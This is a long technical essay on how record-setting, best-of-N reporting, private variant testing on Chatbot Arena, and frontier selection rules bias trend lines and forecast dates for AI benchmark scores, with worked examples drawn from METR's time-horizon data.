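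Over the first ten models, the true rise is 0.9, but the running maximum rises by 2.79 on average, an overstatement of 1.89. The slope from first point to last is therefore 3.1 times the true slope. Over the first 20 models, it is 2.2 times the true slope. Between models 20 and 40, the true rise is 2.0 and the overstatement grows by only 0.13, so the slope is 6% too high.

With constant noise and steady drift, record-value bias settles to a constant offset and inflates the slope only near the start of the series. The first model has no earlier competitors, so its score is the record whether it was lucky or not, and it carries no selection bias. Later records are biased, so a line fitted from the first point includes the rise from zero bias to the full offset.

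A least-squares line fitted to the expected running maximum over the first ten models still has 2.85 times the true slope. A line fitted to all 40 is 34% too steep, although the bias hardly changes over the second half. If the forecaster fits only models 20 to 40, but still uses the earlier scores to decide which later ones are records, the line is only 6% too steep.

For long series, there is a simple expression for how steep the running maximum is at any moment:

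current slope ≈ c / (1 − e^(−nc/s)).

The quantity nc/s is the total true improvement since the series began, in units of the noise scale s. The current slope is 58% too high when nc/s is 1, 16% too high when it is 2, and 5% too high when it is 3. Once models have truly improved by 3s, or about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise, the running maximum climbs at almost the right rate, regardless of how many models that took.

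Faster drift also shrinks the offset. When models improve by a full noise scale each time (c = 1), the limit is only 0.46, and the overstatement reaches 0.41 by the third model. The slope over the first ten models is then 5% too high. With no drift, the overstatement is s ln n, which grows without limit. Athletics may be close to this case. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) derives formulas for how records improve even when performance is constant, and finds true improvement in only 20–50% of the disciplines it examines for world records.

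An offset can move a forecast date a long way even if it doesn't change the slope. If the forecast is about the ability of an average new model, the line reaches the target level B/c models too early. At one release a month, this error is less than half a model, or about two weeks, for c = 1, and 23.5 models, or nearly two years, for c = 0.1. The error grows when progress is slower because the offset is larger and each unit of offset corresponds to more time.

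Counting only the records that win by a clear margin makes the offset larger in this model, even though it excludes small wins that could easily be luck. With slow drift, a model usually needs a lot of luck to win by a wide margin. *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate, for Gumbel noise, of scores that beat every earlier one by at least a fixed amount δ. The ticket argument extends to this case, and the overstatement is again −s times the logarithm of the rate. With c = 0.1, requiring a margin of 1 lowers the long-run rate from 9.5% to 3.7% and raises the overstatement of a qualifying score from 2.35 to 3.29.

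### What can keep the slope wrong

Drift and luck stay in balance only while the number of candidates, the noise and the pace of progress stay constant. If any of these keeps changing, the records' offset from the true trend changes too, and the slope of the records differs from the true slope.

Researchers first tried to explain frequent sports records by growth in the number of candidates. In *Records in a changing world*, Krug recounts Yang's 1975 proposal that more athletes were competing at each Olympics. If Nₙ equally good athletes compete in round n, the chance of a new record is Nₙ divided by the total number through that round, which is the ticket formula. Yang estimated that the pool grew by about 8% between Games. In the long run, that would produce a new record at only 7% of Games, far fewer than occurred. Ballerini and Resnick therefore added real improvement to the model.

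AI may have both kinds of growth. Suppose that the average new model improves by b per year and that the number of candidates per year grows at a continuous rate g. With Gumbel noise, the tickets issued per year then grow at a rate of g + b/s, and since the running maximum rises by s for each unit of growth in the logarithm of the total, its long-run slope is

s × (g + b/s) = b + sg.

The extra slope, sg, lasts as long as the number of releases keeps growing. The earlier example with 12 releases a year used b = 1.2 and s = 1. With those values, if the number of releases doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the running maximum rises by 1.89 a year instead of 1.2, which is 58% too steep. A large but constant number of releases would raise the line without changing its slope.

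For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the best of K candidates is roughly σ√(2 ln K) above the average. If K grows at rate g, this adds about

σg / √(2 ln K)

to the yearly slope. K here is the number of candidates close enough to the frontier to compete for the record. When K doubles every year, the extra slope is 0.32σ at 10 candidates, 0.23σ at 100 and 0.19σ at 1,000, so it fades, but slowly. Gumbel noise with the same standard deviation would add 0.54σ at every size.

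A fall in the number of candidates flattens the slope. In the Gumbel example, if releases fall by 30% a year, g is −0.36 and the slope drops from 1.2 to 0.84. If they fall by more than about 70% a year, the decline in releases outweighs the improvement in the average model, and the running maximum eventually stops rising.

Changes in the noise can have larger effects. If c stays at 0.1 while s gradually doubles from 1 to 2, the settled overstatement rises from 2.35 to 6.04. It more than doubles because each candidate's improvement is now smaller relative to the noise, so more of the older models could still hold the record. If this happens over 100 models, true ability rises by 10 and the records rise by about 13.7, a slope that is 37% too steep. If the noise instead shrinks from 2 to 1 over the same span, the records rise by only about 6.3.

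Growing noise can create a trend without any progress. Krug studied distributions whose width grows as a power of the number of observations, n, while their centre stays fixed. With a constant width, the number of records grows as ln n. When the width grows, the number of records grows as the square of ln n for exponential noise and as the square root of n for uniform noise (equally likely anywhere within a fixed range). If the width grows in proportion to n, the highest score grows slightly faster than n, which looks like steady improvement on a chart. If uniform noise narrows instead, records become so rare that their expected total stays finite.

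Whether noise grows or shrinks as scores rise can depend on the scale of the chart. On a 100-question test, luck in the answers has a standard deviation of about 5 points for a model that gets 50% right and 2.2 points for one that gets 95% right. On a chart of percentages, the noise shrinks as models approach the ceiling, which flattens the line through the records. Forecasters often convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, to straighten an S-shaped curve. On that scale, the standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.46, so the same luck makes the line steeper.

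The true pace of progress can also change, and records then understate the change. Suppose a settled series with s = 1 slows from 0.1 to 0.05 per model. Over the next 40 models, true ability rises by 2.0, but the running maximum rises by 2.6 on average because the offset is growing towards a higher level. If progress instead speeds up to 0.2 per model, true ability rises by 4.0 over the next 20 models and the running maximum by only 3.4 on average. A line through the latest records can therefore be too shallow when progress accelerates, although the usual complaint is that such lines are too steep.

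If later candidates are worse on average, for example because developers start releasing mostly small, cheap models, the drift is negative. With Gumbel noise, the expected number of records stays finite, and the chart of best scores eventually goes flat. Franke and colleagues suspected that this is true in general, and Gouet and colleagues later worked out when the number of records is finite. A flat chart can therefore result from a change in which models enter the series or from a halt in progress at the frontier.

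### How much the shape of the noise matters

Real scores don't follow a Gumbel distribution exactly, so the table compares four kinds of noise, all with the same standard deviation σ. For each, it gives the long-run average height of the running maximum above the average new model. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces extreme values much more often.

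| Drift per model | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.23σ | 0.23σ | 0.25σ | 0.23σ |
| 0.1σ | 1.08σ | 1.21σ | 1.65σ | 1.63σ |
| 0.01σ | 1.51σ | 2.13σ | 3.40σ | 5.70σ |

When each model improves on the last by a full standard deviation, the shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because only a few neighbouring models could plausibly hold the record and extreme luck rarely decides which one does. When the improvement is a tenth of a standard deviation, the largest offset across noise shapes is about 50% bigger than the smallest. At a hundredth, it is nearly four times as big, because hundreds of models are close enough in ability that one extreme score among them can set the record. A forecaster who applies the Gumbel formula to normal noise will therefore overestimate the bias, by about a third at a drift of 0.1σ and by 60% at 0.01σ.

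*Driven particle in a random landscape* (Le Doussal and Wiese, 2008) shows that a particle dragged by a spring over random obstacles obeys the same equations as records with a trend. Its results give the limiting behaviour of the offset as the drift c shrinks. For exponential noise, the offset grows as the logarithm of σ/c. For normal noise, it grows more slowly, roughly as σ√(2 ln(σ/c)). For bounded noise, it approaches the largest possible error, which is 1.73σ in the uniform case. For noise whose tail falls as a power of its size, it grows as a power of 1/c. These rules describe how the offset grows but are too crude for calculating it. At a drift of 0.01σ, the rule for normal noise gives 3.03σ, while the actual average is 2.13σ.

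The shape of the noise distribution also affects how soon drift outweighs the 1/n decline in the record rate. For small drift, Franke and colleagues write the record rate as 1/n plus a correction proportional to the drift, c. With a drift of 0.1σ, the correction exceeds 1/n after about 8 models for uniform noise and about 20 for exponential noise. Bounded noise therefore gives a smaller offset and a shorter period in which the fitted slope is too steep.

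If the noise has a very heavy upper tail, the offset may never settle. Gouet and colleagues prove that the long-run record rate is above zero only if the drift is positive and the upper tail of the noise has a finite average. For noise with a power-law tail, this means the chance of an error larger than x must fall faster than 1/x. If it falls more slowly, drift no longer affects the long-run record rate, which goes to zero just as it does for equal models. De Haan and Verkade's *On extreme-value theory in the presence of a trend* (1987) examines trends too weak to override how the maximum behaves without a trend.

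The average offset may not settle even when the record rate does. Le Doussal and Wiese find that the average is infinite unless the tail falls faster than 1/x². If the tail falls more slowly than that but fast enough for the record rate to settle, a few enormous errors dominate the average. For example, if the tail falls as 1/x^1.5, the expected overstatement grows roughly as the square root of the number of models. Steady progress outpaces this growth, so the relative error in the slope still shrinks, but shrinking it can take a very long series.

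The noise in benchmark scores is unlikely to have a power-law tail. A percentage can't be wrong by more than 100 points. A time horizon has no such limit, but forecasters fit its logarithm, which turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The Gumbel distribution also has an exponential upper tail, which makes it a reasonable model for the logarithm of a horizon whose errors are occasionally very large.

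METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. This is close to the asymmetry of a Gumbel distribution, where the upper end of a 95% interval is about twice as far from the median as the lower end. One interval is weak evidence, and this one includes noise that all models share, but it suggests that assuming normal noise might understate the bias for models near the top of the task suite.

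The upper tail matters much more than the rest of the distribution. He and Borovkov show that the long-run results for records still hold when the scores follow the lottery-ticket structure only above a rising threshold, as long as the running maximum eventually stays above it. Errors among models far behind the frontier barely affect the records. A forecaster choosing between noise distributions should therefore look at how often leading models score far too high rather than how well a curve fits the whole scatter.

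With other kinds of noise, record points and the running maximum differ in average height above the trend. Under normal noise with a drift of 0.1σ, a new record is on average 1.32σ above the trend, compared with 1.21σ for the running maximum. The higher the best score, the more likely it is to belong to a recent model, because an older, weaker model would have reached it only with an even rarer error. With heavy enough tails, records can average lower than the running maximum, since almost any of the recent models could have produced an extreme score.

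The noise distribution also affects the timing of records. In *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) found that a record makes another record immediately afterwards less likely under normal noise and more likely under heavy-tailed noise, and has no effect under Gumbel noise. Two records in quick succession are therefore not good evidence of faster progress unless the forecaster can rule out heavy-tailed errors.

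## Scores that are the best of several runs or variants

The drift model gives each candidate one score. In practice, a developer may run a test several times, or test several versions of a model, and publish only the highest result.

### What the best of N tries gains

Suppose a developer makes N tries that are equally good, and that luck with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ separates their scores. On average, the highest score then lies e(N) × σ above the true level, where

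e(N) = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. This integral has no simple general solution, so many people use √(2 ln N) instead. That expression describes how the maximum grows when N is enormous, and it is too high for any realistic number of tries. The last column of the table uses a standard deviation of 6 points, a typical figure for one run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

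| Tries | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | √(2 ln N) | Expected gain on AIME, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 13.5 |

Ten tries already give about two-thirds of the gain from 50.

For reruns on the same questions, the relevant σ is the run-to-run noise. More generally, if the errors of any two tries have correlation ρ, the gain shrinks to e(N) × σ√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

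Selecting the record from best-of-several scores raises the expected score further, but by less than selecting it from single-run scores would. If ten equally good models each report the best of ten runs with normal noise, the top score is the highest of 100 draws, which averages 2.51σ above the true level. The reruns account for 1.54σ of that and the choice among models for the other 0.97σ. Choosing among models adds less because best-of-ten scores vary less than single scores, with a standard deviation of 0.59σ. With Gumbel noise of scale s, reporting the best of ten runs shifts the distribution of each model's score up by s ln 10, and the rest of the record calculation stays the same.

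### Lucky runs, chosen answers and pass@k

Developers also use repeated attempts without selecting lucky results, and the labels "best of k" and "pass@k" can make the difference hard to see. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly and takes the whole test five times.

| What the developer reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 60% |
| Highest-scoring whole run | about 70% |
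| Majority answer on each question | 68% |
| Questions with at least one right attempt (pass@5) | 99% |

The highest-scoring run and the majority answer have similar scores, but only the majority answer's extra 8 points reflect a real capability. The developer needs the answer key to know which run scored highest, and another run would still score 60% on average. A majority vote doesn't need the key, so the system would score about 68% on new questions of the same kind, using five times as much computing as a single run. The 68% assumes that the majority answer is right only when at least three of the five attempts are right. If wrong answers rarely agree, two right attempts may be enough, and the score would be higher.

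Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts at a question are right, an unbiased estimate of pass@k for that question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A user can get this level of performance only by recognising a right answer when one appears. For a formal proof, an automatic checker can do that, so pass@k describes what the model and checker can do together. For a medical question, it mostly describes how varied the model's guesses are.

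The average, the best run and pass@k are closer together when a model is more consistent. GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.2% over five OSWorld runs, and its best run and pass@5 were both only slightly higher, at 88%, because the model nearly always got the same result each time it tried a given task. A chart that switches from averages to pass@k partway along will show a jump on many tests, but hardly any on OSWorld.

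### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, in which

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

where R is a model's Arena score. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

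Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The published records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers collected another 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to state their identity. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. The vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. They found no private models from academic labs.

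These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of the operator's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and fourteen models gave no usable answer. The counts may also exaggerate Meta's share, because the period coincided with a major Meta launch. Over a longer period, private testing was common but less extreme. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published for the leaderboard's second anniversary, reports more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests.

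To measure what a developer could gain from publishing the best of several scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, so the 17-point gap was 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. With that much noise, publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores gains about 6 points on average. They also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap was 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

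Singh and colleagues also calculate the gain from more variants. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is 347.4/√3,000, or 6.34 points. For 50 identical variants, they multiply this by √(2 ln 50) and get a gain of 17.7 points. The exact expected maximum is 6.34 × 2.25, or 14.3 points, so their approximation is 24% too high.

### A lucky variant or a better one

Variants usually differ in true ability, and picking the highest scorer then also tends to pick a better model. If true ability has standard deviation σₜ across variants and luck has standard deviation σₙ, the expected gain splits into

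real improvement = e(N) × σₜ² / √(σₜ² + σₙ²)

luck = e(N) × σₙ² / √(σₜ² + σₙ²).

The table applies this to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| True spread among variants | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10 points | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 points | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

A larger spread in the variants' true ability raises the total gain but reduces the part due to luck, because luck less often decides which variant comes first. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 56 points for a spread of 20 and call all of it bias that more votes would not remove. Their formula gives 58.7, and the 56 seems to come from leaving out the noise. But only about 4 points of the gain overstate the chosen variant's ability. The rest is an overstatement only if the score is meant to describe the developer's typical variant.

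The paper's simulation of variants with different abilities has the same problem. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary gives about 100 points from 10. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a total standard deviation of about 27 points, nearly all of it from real differences in ability. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a standard deviation in ability of about 24 points, but a single pair is very weak evidence.

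LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, raised this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which calls the simulated variance arbitrary. In its own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each raised a score by about 11 points through luck, somewhat below the 14.3 that the normal calculation gives. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the same case and adds that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. LMArena's response also objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals for the two identical copies, which the paper now includes.

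LMArena is right about the size of the luck. But a developer that can test 50 variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even if the chosen variant is better. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, and a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among variants. LMArena answered that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It had earlier defended its policy by pointing out that it publishes only the released model's score. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this ignores cherry-picking, because developers can see the private scores before deciding which model to release.

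A variant can also be better at winning Arena votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. However, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena also said Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised to appeal to human preference.

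The paper also identifies distortions unrelated to lucky scores. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, and the operator had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, often without announcing it. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of prompts was changing altered the ranking of the other three. These problems affect comparisons between models even when each developer submits only one model.

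### What the operator changed

Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants per provider at a time. The operator did neither, but promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. Arena added a "preliminary" tag on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag applies to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, but only until the model has "enough" fresh votes.

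Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and see the results privately. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model but cannot stop a test of a public one. If a model goes on the leaderboard before its full release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and final versions are identical. That requirement addresses switching models after the test, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

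New votes gradually dilute the luck in a score if the old votes are kept. Suppose a variant scored highest of 50 identical ones in private testing, with 3,000 votes each, so its score contains 14.3 points of luck. If Arena keeps those votes, 2,000 new ones reduce the luck to 8.6 points, and it takes 27,000 to reduce it to 1.4. Refitting the score without the old votes would remove the bias at once but make the estimate noisier. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though the changelog gives no reason. The bias in a trend line therefore depends on whether its points are launch-day scores or later ones.

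### The best of many teams' submissions

The same arithmetic applies when the tries come from different teams, as in the thousand-classifier example from Møllersen and Holsbø. If m independent classifiers each have probability P of making at most z errors, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ. In their results for classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, the size of the test set matters more than the number of classifiers.

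| Classifiers | Test items | Expected best score | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% | 1.73 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% | 0.96 |

A SOTA score can be stable and still be biased upward. With 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 items, the best score has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, compared with 0.55 for a single classifier. Rerunning the whole competition would therefore produce almost the same top score, which would still be about 1.7 points too high.

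Real classifiers make similar errors, which reduces the bias, but a moderate correlation leaves most of it. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the factor √(1 − ρ) lowers the overstatement from 1.73 points to about 1.2. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.5. Møllersen and Holsbø also find that dependence has a limited effect when accuracy is high.

Differences in true accuracy can matter more. If only ten of the 1,000 classifiers have a true accuracy of 90% and the other 990 have 88%, the weaker ones hardly ever get the top score. The top score is then effectively the best of ten, and the expected overstatement falls to about 0.8 points.

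### Correcting for the number of tries

One remedy dates from 2019, when Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report expected validation performance: the best score they would expect after a given number of tries. To estimate it for n tries, a researcher sorts all B scores from lowest to highest and computes

Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ],

where vᵢ is the ith lowest score. If five tries gave 58, 59.5, 60, 61 and 63, the average is 60.3 and the best is 63, but the expected best of two is about 61.2. The formula can draw the same try twice, so it comes out slightly low. Averaging the higher score over all ten distinct pairs gives 61.45. The method doesn't remove luck from the result, but it allows a fair comparison between a team that made two tries and one that made 50. It also needs every score, including those that developers usually keep private.

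Searching for a good prompt creates the same bias when the search and the final score use the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. After the search, the researcher fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate pool of questions. SIREN splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. A bootstrap over questions gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about which prompt is best.

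Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with 11 open-weight models and four search budgets. They used random search and DSPy, a framework that optimises prompts automatically. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each reported score and a common reference.

| Section and search method | Highest score on the full pool | Top prompt scored on held-out questions | SIREN |
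|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The winner's curse, the part of the best prompt's lead that is due to luck, is smaller than the 1 to 3 points in the first column. The reference uses SIREN's own weights, which favour better prompts only slightly. Two prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt should beat it even on fresh questions. Held-out scoring removes the luck but keeps the preference for the top prompt, so the drop from the first column to the second is a better estimate of the luck. That drop is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, which may be slightly too high because choosing a prompt with only half the questions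 sometimes picks a worse one.

The choice of target also affects the most striking result. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether a tuned prompt beat the default, the highest score agreed with the same reference in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN agreed in 167. Someone who will use only the top prompt would do better to look at its held-out score.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects whole leaderboards. It estimates the bias at each rank by resampling the test's tasks, then subtracts that estimate from the score at that rank. To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction removed most of the bias in the top model's score. Because this bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, a leaderboard built on half the tasks has about 1.4 times the bias of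 the full one.

### A constant or growing number of tries

If the noise is constant, a fixed number of tries raises a trend line without changing its slope. If the number of tries grows over time, the line also becomes steeper. The number of competing models has much the same effect.

Suppose true ability on a 30-problem mathematics test rises by 4 points a year, and scores on single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. The table compares developers who always report the best of five runs with developers who increase the number of runs each year.

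| Year | True ability | Best of five every year | Growing number of runs | Best of the growing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57.0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54% | 61.0% | 2 | 57.4% |
| 2 | 58% | 65.0% | 5 | 65.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 69.0% | 10 | 71.2% |
| 4 | 66% | 73.0% | 20 | 77.2% |

A line through the true abilities reaches 80% in year 7.5. With five runs every year, the fitted line still rises by 4 points a year but reaches 80% in year 5.8. If the number of runs grows over time, the fitted line rises by 6.8 points a year, which is 71% too steep, and reaches 80% in year 4.3. Each doubling of the number of runs adds less to the expected best score than the one before. Going from one run to two adds 3.4 points, while going from ten to twenty adds 2.0.

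Better reporting has the opposite effect and makes progress look slower than it is. If developers switch from publishing the best of ten runs to publishing an average of many, later scores lose the 9.2 points that came from luck. A forecaster should therefore record how each score was produced, even if every developer followed the normal practice of their time.

Luck can explain little of the long-run trend on Arena because scores have risen so fast. Arena reports that the average score of its top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in just under three years. Even if the leading developers had gone from testing one variant to testing 50 identical ones over that period, luck would have added only about 14 points, or 3% of the rise. The same 14 points matter far more over a few weeks. Singh and colleagues note that in November 2024 a Gemini model took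 first place on the 14th, a version of ChatGPT-4o on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. They think it unlikely that Google could have done this without testing several variants at once.

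## Choosing which models count as the frontier, and how the forecast date moves

A frontier rule determines which models a forecaster includes when fitting the trend line. Some rules select models by their measured scores, so luck affects which ones are included. Others use only what people knew before anyone ran the test.

### What each frontier rule selects on

Under the usual rule, a model counts as frontier if it sets a record at release. Looser rules count any model that ranks among the top k at release, or that scores within some margin of the previous best. All of these rules use measured scores, so they select on noise, but a model needs less luck to qualify under the looser ones.

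The linear drift model with Gumbel noise shows how much less. If p is the share of models that set a record, the share that come within a margin m of the best earlier score is

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−m/s)),

and the average overstatement of those models' scores is again −s times the logarithm of that share. The table uses the earlier example, with a noise scale s of 1 and a true improvement of 0.1 per model, once the series has settled.

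| Frontier rule | What decides whether a model enters | Share of models that enter | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at release | Measured score | 9.5% | 2.35 |
| Top three at release | Measured score | 27% | about 1.5 |
| Within 1 of the best | Measured score | 22% | 1.50 |
| Within 2 of the best | Measured score | 44% | 0.83 |
| Each developer's flagship | The developer's naming and marketing | Varies | None from the test's noise |
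| Evaluator's advance choice | What the evaluator expects or needs to know | Varies | None from the test's noise |
| All models | Nothing | 100% | 0 |

The rules that use scores give parallel lines in the long run because their offsets are constant, but their forecast dates differ. The line through the records reaches any target 8.5 models sooner than the line through models within 1 of the best.

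Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a version of the flagship rule that counts the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not minor variants. A developer names a model before an outside evaluator tests it, so luck in the evaluator's test can't affect which models are included. But developers run their own tests first, and if these share questions with the evaluator's test, some luck can carry over. Forecasters must also judge which variants are minor. And a forecaster who chooses three developers because they have led so far is still selecting on results, but by company rather than by model.

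Evaluators also avoid selecting on a test's noise if they decide in advance which models to test and publish disappointing results too. METR has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish every estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. Unequal effort can still favour some models. For the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks getting the best performance out of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ran most other models on the same software with at most minor changes.

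Fitting the trend line to all models removes selection on the score, but the line then describes the average model. If developers start releasing more small, cheap models, the line flattens even when the best models are improving as fast as before.

### A stall that stays hidden until it ends

A line fitted only to record scores does not depend on how much time has passed since the last record. Suppose that the best time horizon doubles every four months for two years, with a record each time, and then no model sets a record for a year. In month 35, the forecaster has the same seven points as in month 24, so the fitted doubling time is still four months. If the target is ten doublings above the starting level, the line reaches it in month 40.

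In month 36, a new model sets a record one doubling above the last. The fitted doubling time jumps to 4.9 months, and the forecast date moves from month 40 to nearly month 47. The evidence for the slowdown had built up over the previous year, but it enters the fit all at once when the new record is set.

A line fitted to monthly values of the running maximum would have flattened gradually. By month 35, its doubling time would have been 5.0 months, with the target forecast for month 49. But this method counts a record again for every month that it stands, and lucky records tend to stand longer. Because the repeated values aren't new measurements, ordinary error bars are also too narrow.

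Epoch AI used both the daily running maximum and a version that draws straight lines between consecutive records. Interpolating prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But an interpolated series can't show a stall that is still under way, because there is no later record to draw a line to.

How long a gap has to be before it suggests a slowdown depends on the noise. In the Gumbel model, the chance that j models in a row fail to set a record is

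(1 − p)ʲ = e^(−cj/s).

Here cj is the improvement that the trend predicts over those j models. Once that improvement reaches 3s, the chance of seeing no record is 5%. If horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, s is about 0.39 doublings and 3s is about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every four months, going roughly five months without a record would be surprising.

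That calculation assumes that someone has tested the new models. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases, so a flat stretch on its chart may only reflect a backlog. Before treating a flat stretch as a stall, a forecaster should count how many of the models that could plausibly have set a record have a published score.

### Which models METR's line passes through

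Epoch AI describes the record-at-release rule as the default in both its own earlier analyses and METR's. METR does not state a rule in its January 2026 announcement, but it counts 17 "SoTA models" among the 33 measured on the old suite and 11 among the 14 on the new one. Given Epoch AI's description and these counts, METR probably fitted its published line to the record setters only.

If the 33 models had been equally good, luck alone would have produced about four records. The 17 records in METR's data therefore reflect mostly real improvement, along with METR's habit of testing models it expects to do well.

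The higher share on the new suite, 11 of 14, comes partly from how METR chose which models to measure again. It left out some models because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the software, or had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. The last reason selects models by their earlier scores. New runs remove some of the luck this introduces, but 155 of the 228 tasks carried over from the old suite, so a model that happened to suit those tasks kept most of its advantage. Leaving models out also means that only three of those measured again didn't set records, too few for a useful comparison.

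In METR's old-suite horizons for ten models from 2025, the record rule can include or exclude a model because of a difference far smaller than the noise. Claude Opus 4.1 qualifies because its horizon of 114 minutes beat Grok 4's 109, although its 95% interval ran from 56 to 215 minutes. It held the record for two days, until GPT-5 came out. Claude Opus 4 does not qualify because its 86 minutes fell short of o3's 94.

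The next table shows lines fitted to those ten horizons under several rules and extended to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of human work. The margin rule admits models within a quarter of a doubling of the best earlier horizon. The shorter flagship list contains Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Opus 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

| Rule | Models in the fit | Doubling time in days | Line reaches 167 hours |
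|---|---|---|---|
| Record at release | 7 | 147 | February 2028 |
| Within a quarter of a doubling | 9 | 155 | April 2028 |
| All ten models | 10 | 150 | March 2028 |
| Five flagships | 5 | 122 | August 2027 |
| Five flagships and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 142 | January 2028 |

The five flagships, not the record rule, give the earliest date here, even though luck in METR's test played no part in choosing them. This is because Opus 4.5's long horizon has a large influence on a line through five points. Whether Sonnet 4.5 counts as a flagship changes the date by almost five months, more than switching from records to all ten models does.

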